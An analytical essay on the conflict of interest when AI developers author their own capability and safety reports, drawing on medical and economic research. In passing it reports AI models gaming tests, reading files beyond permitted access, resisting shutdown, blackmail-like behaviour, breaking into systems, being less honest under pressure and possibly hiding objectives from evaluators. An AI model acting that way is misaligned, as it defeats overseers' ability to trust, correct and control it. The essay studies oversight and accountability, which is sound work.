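# Conflict of interest when AI developers write their own capability and safety reports

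## The reports AI developers write about their own models

When a company releases a new artificial intelligence (AI) model, it usually publishes a report on what the model can do, how the company tested it and what dangers the tests revealed. The company's own staff run most of those tests and write the report. This creates a conflict of interest, because the company owes an honest judgment to the customers, officials, investors and journalists who rely on the report, but profits if that judgment is favourable. Proposed remedies range from reporting rules to giving the work to auditors whom the developer neither chooses nor pays.

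### From model cards to risk reports

These documents descend from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They intended it to be a one- or two-page record of who made a model, what uses it was made for, and what data was behind it. It would also give separate test results for different groups of people, so that the buyer of a face-analysis system could see whether it failed more often on some faces than on others. One of their worked examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. Because such a program does only one job, a page of error rates covers most of what a user needs to know.

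General-purpose language models can answer questions about law and virology, write software and operate computers, so developers moved to a longer format, the system card, which covers safety tests and safeguards as well as abilities. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes model and system cards as close to a standard among developers, few of whom have adopted other proposed formats. It also reports that the cards differ, particularly in which test results they include.

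The newest format is the risk report, in which a developer argues from evidence how large the danger from its models is. Such an argument depends far more on the developer's judgment than a page of error rates does. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tried the format in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developer's intentions at "very low, but not fully negligible"; two colleagues reviewed the text. Anthropic made the reports regular in February 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of the same danger on eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that the company has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong. It then lists limitations and gives an overall verdict.

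### Inside a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, 2026, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable, the public version, has filters that block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters, and only vetted users can access it directly. Anthropic replaced both with version 5.2 in November. The newer card has much the same structure, judging by the outline that Mowshowitz (2026) works through in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

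| Part of the card | Pages | One thing Anthropic reports there |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | It treats the model as able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, but not as a substitute for the rare experts needed to invent new ones |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | The model built 245 working attacks in 250 attempts on known flaws in an outdated Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed |
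| Safeguards | 18 | The model answered single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than recent Claude models |
| Safety when acting as an agent | 13 | It resisted planted malicious instructions better than any earlier Claude model on an outside benchmark |
| Alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) | 49 | It was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models |
| Model welfare | 27 | Its most frequent stated concern was whether its reports about itself are valid |
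| Capabilities | 40 | It beat its predecessors on most tests |

Much of what Anthropic reports about its own model is unflattering. Anthropic discloses that the model exploited a flaw in an outside tester's setup to read files it should not have reached, and that the company has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A company that cared only about sales would have left these things out. But Anthropic itself rated the file-reading incident as low in severity and decided what "low" risk means.

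Some of the most important evidence is not public. In the card, Anthropic considers whether the model could automate AI research, which might speed up every other danger. It concludes that the model could not, mainly because its own staff used the model daily and did not find it close to replacing them. The company describes the model's failures in general terms without quoting examples, and in the public risk report it has blacked out many of its internal measures of research speed. Outsiders can assess the reasoning but have little evidence to check it against.

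### Four terms from testing

An *evaluation* is any test of what a model can do or tends to do. In one evaluation, Anthropic and a partner firm paired biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included experts in plant disease and three did not. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the teams with experts, which suggests that the model made up for much of the expertise the other teams lacked.

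A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, so that models can be compared. ExploitBench, for instance, has 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a program checks how many of 16 steps the model completes, from causing a crash to running arbitrary code on the machine.

*Elicitation* is the effort a tester puts into getting a model's best performance. Anthropic ran ExploitBench in two ways. When the model made a single attempt and could stop early, it completed an average of 11.80 steps. When an automatic message urged it to keep trying whenever it stopped short, the average rose to 12.61, an increase of about 7 percent with the same model and tasks. Anthropic published both figures, but a developer could publish only one without saying anything false.

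A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the level it calls Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model.

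Few thresholds are defined by a number. Anthropic's higher biological threshold depends on whether a model could substitute for one of a handful of world-leading specialists. Mowshowitz, a writer who has reviewed many of these cards, agreed that version 5.2 falls short of it, but wanted to know what score would have counted as crossing. He rejected Anthropic's decision on automated research outright. The company's test for that threshold is, roughly, whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, and the non-profit evaluator METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, perhaps as much as three. The developer currently decides whether a threshold has been crossed, and who decides matters a great deal when an estimate is that close.

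### One release, from first test to publication

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company calls a voluntary framework, names the catastrophes to test for and sets the thresholds. Anthropic therefore chose the main questions for the September card before the model existed. It can also drop them. Recent models had outscored the best humans on many of its automated tests of research skill, so it did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1.

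Staff test "snapshots", copies of the model saved at different points in training. Some are "helpful-only" copies without safeguards, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens will look less capable than it is. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a 24-hour check before staff could use it in tools that let it act on its own. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of that model's card, teams ran about a dozen assessments in parallel in that time and missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged later.

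Developers invite some outsiders to take part at this stage. Anthropic gave METR access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, along with the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR based its assessment mainly on this information and ran a few tests of its own. It judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. It also suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much an earlier model sped up their work, and it stated that it had not set out to verify whether Mythos 5.1 stayed below any threshold. Anthropic published the findings in its card and cited them in its summary as consistent with its own view. Selected customers may also get early access. Some ran their own tests before the June launch of Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic published their feedback in its announcement.

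Anthropic's policy sets out who writes and approves a risk report, which each system card then updates for a new model. In-house experts draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses, and trusted outsiders usually comment. The chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy give final approval and decide on any deployment plans that depend on the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with power to appoint directors, normally hear afterwards. They must approve the report themselves only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose much of the same risk anyway. According to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy, since April 2026 the trust can also request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers.

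The developer publishes the system card and the sales announcement when it releases the model, and that is when nearly everyone outside the company first sees any results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with two solved problems in black hole physics, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that the model formalised in 30 hours, and the price.

Developers sometimes correct or expand these reports after publishing them. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic fixed charts that carried the wrong model's name. In the card for Mythos Preview, it corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of the group's report. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3. Six days later, after the first market analyses had come out, it expanded the alignment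 section, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Independent commentary takes longer still. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's assessment of one part of the August report, was published on October 20. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to cut any passage or block publication but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

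### Who does the testing

Evaluations can be sorted by the evaluator's ties to the developer. In first-party evaluation, which accounts for most of the September card, the developer tests its own model. In second-party evaluation, a contractor working for the developer does the testing. In third-party evaluation, the tester has no commercial or contractual tie to the developer, such as a university group that buys ordinary access and publishes what it finds.

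The label "third-party" often covers anyone who is not the developer. Reuel and colleagues use it roughly that way in their study of reporting on social effects such as bias and privacy, which counted 152 purely third-party sources among 183 that appeared after release. METR's October review does not qualify under the stricter definition, because Anthropic could have vetoed it. People disagree about whether an evaluator can be independent while relying on the developer for access, or even while working in its offices.

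Outside testing cannot fully replace the developer's account. Reuel and colleagues found that third parties covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously than developers did, but only the developer can report with authority where the training data came from, what the training cost, or who screened content.

### Who relies on the reports, and why few can check them

Reuel and colleagues observe that everyone from policymakers to end users tends to take published results as they stand, partly because reading a model card requires no computing power. The European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help identify models that pose systemic risk, and both the EU and California now attach legal duties to parts of what developers disclose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, recommends that policymakers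 require companies to publish information about their models and pair that duty with independent checks, an approach it sums up as "trust but verify".

Investors read analysts' assessments, which draw on developers' system cards. Patience (2026) published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a market assessment based on OpenAI's own benchmark comparisons and system card, one day after the model's launch. He reported bad news as well as good, including a decline in how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning for signs of misalignment. Journalists also find stories in these documents that they would struggle to get elsewhere. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) takes its headline fact from Anthropic's August risk report. Her article is a fair argument for letting developers write about themselves, because the company held the information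 and chose to publish it.

Even competitors depend on one another's reports. Anthropic generally takes its figures for rival models from the rivals' publications or from public leaderboards, and runs only some of the tests itself. A single comparison chart can therefore reflect several companies' choices about elicitation.

Besides the cost, outsiders lack the access they need to repeat some of the tests. Requests that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters flag go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a customer who reran the Firefox test through the public product would largely be measuring Opus 4.8. Several of the biology scores come from a helpful-only copy that the public cannot use. CoBench, one of Anthropic's research tests, recreates the company's codebase, logs and staff messages from a past moment and asks the model to find the cause of a fault that Anthropic's engineers once solved.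 Outsiders cannot run it unless Anthropic shares those files.

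## What a conflict of interest is, and what it does to honest people

Much of the careful thinking about conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers have long taken money from companies whose products they judge. In 1993 the political philosopher Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted, with his examples, in Spevick 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). The primary interest is whatever a person's role obliges them to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The secondary interest is something else they stand to gain, such as money.

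A US Institute of Medicine committee that included Thompson later adjusted the wording. *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (Lo and Field, 2009), the committee's report, defined a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of undue influence. By this definition, a conflict exists whether or not it affects anyone's judgment, so pointing one out describes a researcher's position and need not be an accusation.

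The committee regarded most secondary interests as legitimate within limits. Wanting a promotion, recognition or a return on an investment is wrong only when it outweighs the primary interest in a decision. Policies focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship, but the committee did not think money was necessarily more corrupting.

The committee argued that outsiders can rarely establish a professional's motives, and that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. It was answering professionals, who often say that they would never let money sway them, or that critics should judge the work and ignore the finances. Many people who rely on a professional's decision cannot judge its quality, and even experts may not be able to until the damage has happened. Readers of a system card are in much the same position, since they cannot rerun tests that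 need a copy of the model without safeguards.

The philosopher Michael Davis, in his *Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, considers an engineer whose university wants him on a committee that hands out research money while he is applying for some of it. The engineer is competent, but his stake makes his judgment less reliable. He might mark rival proposals down, or he might "bend over backward to be fair" and mark them up, and he cannot know which he is doing. The university knows about his application and still wants him, but Davis advises him to turn down the seat or give up his own proposal. A developer that writes its own system card keeps both roles, since it assesses a model it has a stake in. Readers also know about this conflict, but they usually have no one else to write the card.

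An AI developer takes on a primary interest of this kind when it invites people to rely on its judgment about danger. It then has a duty to judge honestly, even though companies, unlike doctors, take no oath to put others first. Developers offer system cards as assessments, and officials and customers use them that way. People don't complain of a conflict of interest when a car maker writes its own brochure, because they don't expect a brochure to be impartial. The concept therefore fits the safety chapters of a system card better than it fits a launch announcement.

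### Fraud, error and ordinary bias

A developer that invented a benchmark score would be committing fraud, which requires intent. The Institute of Medicine's committee thought such offences needed quite different procedures from conflicts of interest. But a stake in the results can do damage without any intent. The Online Ethics Center, in *Conflicts of Interest*, warns that unintentional bias can be a more serious threat than deliberate misconduct, because biased researchers do not know how their behaviour has changed.

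An error, such as the wrong model name that Anthropic had to correct on some of its charts, can help or hurt the company that makes it. Bias pushes results in one direction, and it can affect even people who have nothing to gain. For example, graders may score answers differently when they know which ones came from a machine. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) presents a checklist for studies in which people grade a language model's answers to medical questions. Ye, Mitchell and colleagues first listed conflict of interest beside faults such as badly chosen questions. With the agreement of their whole panel, they then moved it to a separate set of considerations, because a conflict may be a source of bias without being a mechanism of bias itself. Someone who finds a conflict still has to look for where it affected the work.

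Some dilemmas involve two duties and no private gain. The committee called these conflicts of obligation and gave the example of a doctor whose patient has a contagious disease and wants it kept secret. A developer faces one when a full account of its biology tests would inform the public but also help someone make a weapon. Cutting the details may be right, but readers can't tell from the report whether the developer cut them for security or to protect its reputation.

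### Four hard cases

A developer that publishes damaging findings, as Anthropic did when it disclosed the file-reading incident, still has a conflict of interest, because the conflict comes from the company's position. The committee allowed that past behaviour might count when judging how likely undue influence is, so such candour deserves some credit. It is hard to say how much, because readers cannot compare what a company published with what it left out.

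Lo and Field's committee judged how severe a conflict is by how valuable the secondary interest is, how close the relationship is, how much discretion the person has, how much harm could follow and who could hold the person to account. It considered shares in a small biotechnology company a strong interest, because one trial can multiply their value or wipe it out. A safety researcher whose savings are mostly in her employer's shares, and who decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, has a severe conflict by these criteria. If she only runs a benchmark that a program scores, she has much less discretion, even with the same shares. Selling the shares would reduce the conflict, but she would still have a salary, a career and colleagues who want to release the model.

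A firm that tests a rival's model has no reason to flatter it, but gains if the model looks bad. Its results may be a useful check on the developer's own, but the firm has a conflict of interest too.

A company may profit from seeming dangerous. A finding that its model can break into well-defended computers is a warning, but it may also impress investors and customers who want a powerful model. The definition covers this case because it does not specify which way the secondary interest pulls. Readers therefore cannot simply assume that the truth is worse than the developer reports.

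### The case against self-authored disclosure

The argument for taking these reports away from developers has five premises.

1. Developers have a stake in how their models look.
2. They control what gets tested and what gets printed.
3. Stakes of this kind shift results even among honest people.
4. Readers cannot correct for the shift.
5. An independent body would be less biased and no less competent.

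Someone can accept that developers have a stake in the results and control the tests, and still reject the conclusion. Professional standards might keep the results accurate, or readers might discount the reports by about the right amount. The final premise is a comparison, and it could be false even if all the others are true, because a biased author who knows the model well may be more useful than a neutral one who doesn't.

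After consulting on AI audits, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, accepted in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that companies may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be. It also noted that companies had better access to the relevant material and, at the time, more mature methods. Some respondents warned that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results. The NTIA concluded that self-assessment was valuable but unlikely to be enough.

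Psychologists and medical researchers have not settled all five premises, but they have spent decades on the one about honest people.

### What a stake does to judgment

Jason Dana reviews the experiments in *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest*, an appendix to the Institute of Medicine's report. In one, people filled in questionnaires and then divided some money between themselves and a stranger who had done the same job. They could have kept it all, but almost everyone sent the stranger a share. Those who had worked twice as long as the stranger and finished twice as much kept twice as much money, which is fair if pay should follow work. Those who had worked half as long and finished half as much kept about half the money, which is fair if everyone should get the same. Both principles are defensible, and on average people used the one that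 gave them more money.

Anthropic's two ExploitBench scores were also defensible, and Anthropic published both. The experiment suggests what might happen when a developer has to pick one score.

George Loewenstein and colleagues designed a bargaining experiment in 1992 that makes it harder to believe these people knew what they were doing. They gave pairs of people the documents from a real lawsuit, assigned one person in each pair to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and asked them to agree on a payment. The longer the pair argued, the less money there was to divide. If they failed to agree, a neutral judge's ruling decided the payment. Before bargaining, each person privately predicted that ruling and earned money for being accurate.

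No one could gain from a slanted prediction, yet the plaintiffs predicted substantially higher awards than the defendants did. Pairs whose predictions were further apart were less likely to settle, and failing to settle cost both sides money. In a follow-up, the researchers told people which side they were on only after they had read the documents. Their predictions were closer to a neutral party's, and many more pairs settled. The stake had apparently changed how people read the evidence, which suggests it matters whether a developer's staff know the hoped-for answer before they read a test's transcripts.

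Warning participants about the bias did little good. After the researchers explained it and checked that they had understood, participants became better at spotting it in their opponents, but those who admitted they might be biased themselves tended to underestimate by how much.

Doctors show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Dana cites a survey in which 61 percent of medical residents said that drug promotions did not influence them, while only 16 percent believed the same of other doctors. In another study, two drug companies paid for 20 doctors at one hospital to attend seminars. All but one of the doctors said beforehand that this would not affect them. The hospital's use of each company's drug then rose, both in absolute terms and relative to the national average.

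Most of these experiments involved small sums, and the participants had no professional reputation to protect. The experiments show that sincere people can slant their judgment without noticing, but they did not measure how much a research team with written procedures and critical colleagues would do so.

### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Drug trials come closer, because they have protocols, specialists and a lot of money at stake. The best-known review of how company funding relates to trial outcomes is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), published by Cochrane, an international organisation that pools the results of medical research. The review collected 75 papers that compared company-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body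 of Medical Science*, those papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

Lundh and colleagues reported their results as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means an outcome occurred 27 percent more often in company-sponsored studies. If 50 in 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
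|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding (hiding who received which treatment) | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

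The reviewers graded the quality of the evidence as moderate on whether products work, low on conclusions and very low on harms. The range for harms is so wide that we can learn almost nothing from it. Sponsored studies were no worse than others on standard measures of method, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and they were better on blinding. A reader who checked each study for the usual faults would therefore not have found the cause of the difference.

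The row on agreement shows one way to favour a product without changing any data. ProMarket, an economics website, describes a trial in which sertraline's maker paid researchers to compare the drug with another antidepressant, venlafaxine. The trial found that the drugs worked equally well, but the researchers recommended sertraline because it had fewer side effects. Venlafaxine's maker found that venlafaxine worked significantly better.

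The overall pattern could arise without anyone misreading a result. Companies may pay for trials only when they already have good reason to think a drug works, which is innocent. They may also compare the drug with a weak alternative, which is less innocent. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that drug companies do both. She then removed both explanations by looking only at cases where different funders had tested the same combination of psychiatric drugs.

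One of her examples is Effexor, which Wyeth introduced in 1993 to compete with Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the drugs in her data, a drug looked 49 percent more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its manufacturer was involved. It was also 73 percent more likely to come out best in the trial. The effect was larger when she compared only industry-funded trials, which often test one maker's drug against another's. This is some reason to be wary when AI companies test their rivals.

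Oostrom also looked for the cause. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same drugs had similar patients, doses and lengths, and adjusting for these hardly changed the result. Selective publication explained most of the difference. Companies' trials were more likely to be published when the company's drug did well, and the effect shrank when Oostrom added the unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Selective publication may also be why the Cochrane reviewers found so little wrong with the individual studies, since the missing trials were not available for them to grade.

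Oostrom's findings support the premise that having a stake in the outcome shifts results, but they are less clear about whether this happens to honest people. Someone who doesn't publish a disappointing trial may be deceiving themselves, or may know exactly what the trial found and be making a commercial decision. The laboratory experiments are therefore better evidence of innocent bias, though the drug trials better show that the published record is slanted. Most of the slant in Oostrom's data depended on control over publication, which AI developers also have.

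More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials that companies funded alone and 80 percent of those they funded with others. The gap between trials with a company employee among the authors and trials without one was similar. These figures are not adjusted for differences between the drugs, so they are weaker evidence than Oostrom's. However, in *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019) could not tell whether reviewers with financial ties reached different results from reviewers without them. They still advised readers to rely mainly on reviews by people with no such ties.

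### Why declaring the conflict may not help

The usual remedy, declaring the conflict so that readers can make allowances, can make matters worse, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They paid people to guess the value of a jar of coins accurately, with help from advisers. Some of the advisers stood to gain if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to reveal their stake, they exaggerated more than when they could keep it hidden. The people they advised discounted the advice somewhat, but generally not enough.

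The same researchers later studied why disclosure can make advice more biased, and *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) describes two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discounting they expect, and they may feel entitled to push harder because they have given fair warning.

Other laboratories have had mixed results, with some finding that disclosure does less harm, or even helps, when advisers face penalties or the people they advise learn how earlier advice turned out. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, question these results. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments where the adviser is unrealistically obviously lying, whereas bias in medicine is often unintentional and much harder to spot. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the argument is reasonable.

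Laws that make drug companies disclose their payments to doctors have had mixed results. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarises several studies. After Massachusetts passed such a law, doctors there prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. A federal law had little effect on average payments, and companies then paid more money to fewer doctors. In states with public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

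An AI developer's name is on the front of its system card, so readers can always see the conflict of interest. The coin-jar experiment gives some reason to doubt that they allow for it properly. The experiment is weaker evidence about how the card's authors behave, because a single adviser in an experiment is in a quite different position from a team whose colleagues, critics and competitors will all read the card.

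### How far drug trials resemble model testing

Drug companies and AI developers both pay for most of the testing of their own products, and both help decide which results are published. Oostrom cites an estimate that industry funds 70 percent of clinical trials. Drug companies have less freedom in some respects. The trials she studied were double-blind, so neither patients nor researchers knew who was taking which drug, and she could compare the trials on standard measures of improvement. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration then reviews the manufacturer's evidence. An AI developer's staff usually know which model is theirs. They choose the tests, the tools and the number of attempts, and their own company decides whether the result crosses a threshold. That much discretion makes a conflict more severe by the committee's criteria.

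A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, yet companies still run several on the same drug and more often publish the ones with favorable results. An AI developer can often repeat a benchmark in an afternoon, so selective reporting costs it far less. But outsiders can also rerun public benchmarks once the model is on sale, which gives the developer a reason to be careful. Software scores many of these benchmarks, which leaves less room for interpretation than a psychiatrist has when rating a patient's mood.

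The biggest difference is that a drug maker wants its drug to work, while an AI developer wants high scores in programming but may prefer low ones in biology or deception, or may gain something from looking dangerous. The Cochrane figure of 27 percent therefore can't serve as a standard discount on developers' results. Findings on harms are the closest medical equivalent to safety findings, and the reviewers had only four papers on harms, which showed no clear direction.

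Oostrom could measure the effect of sponsorship because other people had tested the same drugs against each other. To measure it in AI, outsiders would have to run a developer's tests on the same version of the model, with the same tools and the same number of attempts.

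## What developers gain and lose by disclosing

The case against self-authored disclosure starts from the premise that developers have a stake in how their models look. Anthropic's stake became unusually visible in November 2026, when it first sold shares to the public. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares cost $83 in the offering and opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day (Dina, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, 2026). At that valuation, a 1 percent move in the share price changes the company's value by about $20 billion, and staff share in the gain or loss.

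It is harder to say which way the stake pushes, because customers, investors, officials and staff want different things from the same report.

### The same ability as an asset and a danger

Customers pay for what a model can do, so developers fill their launch announcements with achievements. In a risk report, the developer has to argue that the same abilities pose little danger, as Anthropic (2025) did in its pilot report. A model that can work for days without supervision offers customers cheap labour, but a safety reviewer has to consider that it could do a lot of damage before anyone checked on it.

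The clearest example is AI research. In its September system card, Anthropic judged that its model fell short of the threshold for automating this work. Investors have reason to hope that its models will reach that threshold. Eight weeks later, Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's share prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that having AI build better AI was Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if the plan failed. The card and the prospectus don't contradict each other, since one describes a current model and the other a goal. But Anthropic has a reason to describe its progress as fast to shareholders and slow to regulators. In November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an independent group's estimate that the company was developing AI about twice as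 fast as a year earlier. Shareholders could welcome that pace, but it is close to the company's threshold.

### What Anthropic told investors

Before selling shares to the public, an American company must publish a prospectus listing the risks to buyers. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft on June 1 and made the document public on October 26. The risk section filled more than 90 pages, about a third of the filing, as Mills reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). It ran to 69,800 words, while Meta's ran to 15,600.

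Anthropic warned in its S-1 that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. It also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted Anthropic's further admissions that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned may decline as they get better at hiding their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

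A long list of risks is weak evidence of candour, even when the company is trying to raise $81 billion and might be expected to leave them out. Investors who lose money can sue over a risk that the company failed to mention, while an unnecessary warning does it very little harm.

Two critics thought the filing fell short. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic had said little about the risks to people other than investors. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic, wanting to sound like a normal business, had mentioned extinction only briefly and had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

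According to *Voluntary Disclosure and Informed Trading*, disclosing more in an ordinary share offering can reassure investors who fear that others know more than they do, but strategically withholding information can bring the company a higher expected price.

### What an unwelcome finding costs

Publishing bad news can attract regulatory scrutiny. Anthropic told investors that regulators had used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors" face, and might do so again (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). Anthropic also feared "political backlash" over its public positions on safety. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) says this could include investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts.

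A bad finding can also force a developer to stop work. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, the company described what its own discoveries had cost it that year:

- In February, it threw away three days of training after noticing that a model had learned to game its tests.
- In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them.
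- In the spring, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.
- After the break-ins, it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and it paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

A developer that fears the consequences of disclosing a worrying result has a reason to dismiss it as a false alarm. Anthropic found something similar on a small scale. Its automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings, so those tasks stayed in use longer. Anthropic does not say why, and the reviewers may simply have been overworked, since the company was producing new tasks faster than it could check them.

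Developers can sometimes reduce what they would lose from a finding of danger by adopting safeguards before making it. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it adopted stronger protections against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for them. Mowshowitz approved in *Claude 4 You*, arguing that a company that might need such measures soon needs them now. The decision also let Anthropic sell the model without first proving that it was dangerous or safe. This approach works only when a developer can launch the model with the safeguards in place.

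Competition makes every delay more damaging to a developer. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that, when Anthropic filed its draft prospectus, analysts thought listing before OpenAI could be decisive because investors might not be willing to fund two such large offerings at once. Anthropic acknowledged to investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. It has called for the whole industry to agree on a way to slow down, but Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone. A developer that stops by itself bears all the losses, while its rivals share the benefit of a safer world and may also take its customers.

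### Reasons to publish bad news

Anthropic told investors that any safety controversy, real or perceived, could seriously damage its business. That gives it a reason to hide an incident, but also to avoid being caught hiding one. Companies give AI models access to their code and their customers' data, so they need to believe that the developer would tell them if something went wrong. If a model caused a disaster that insurers could not cover, the developer would face the claims itself, and evidence that it had hidden a warning would make its position worse.

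Staff also give developers reasons both for and against disclosing. A reassuring report makes it easier for employees to keep building something that worries them. But many of Anthropic's employees, and some of its senior leaders, have signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development. People with those views may leave or speak out if they think the company is misleading the public. Lansing recalls that in September Anthropic's chief executive publicly affirmed a whistleblower from his own company.

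A developer may also want governments to believe that the danger is real. Anthropic has lobbied for rules on advanced AI, and an honest account of its own models' failures is some of the best evidence it can offer. But Lansing regards open talk of danger as good publicity, and she thinks Anthropic wants to keep control of how governments regulate it. She cites a report that the company quietly proposed a bill that would let the government block a model posing an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Even if she is right about the motive, the publicity depends on the company continuing to publish unflattering facts.

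### Why silence might give a company away

These incentives would matter less if readers always treated silence as a bad sign. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued that readers should do so, and that companies would therefore disclose everything voluntarily.

Suppose models' safety scores range evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can either publish it truthfully or stay silent. Customers pay according to the score they expect. If every developer stayed silent, customers would assume the average score of 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Customers would then realise that the silent developers all scored below 50, and would lower their estimate for that group to 25. Now every developer between 25 and 50 would gain by publishing. The estimate would fall to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on, until only a developer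 with a score of 0 had nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling.

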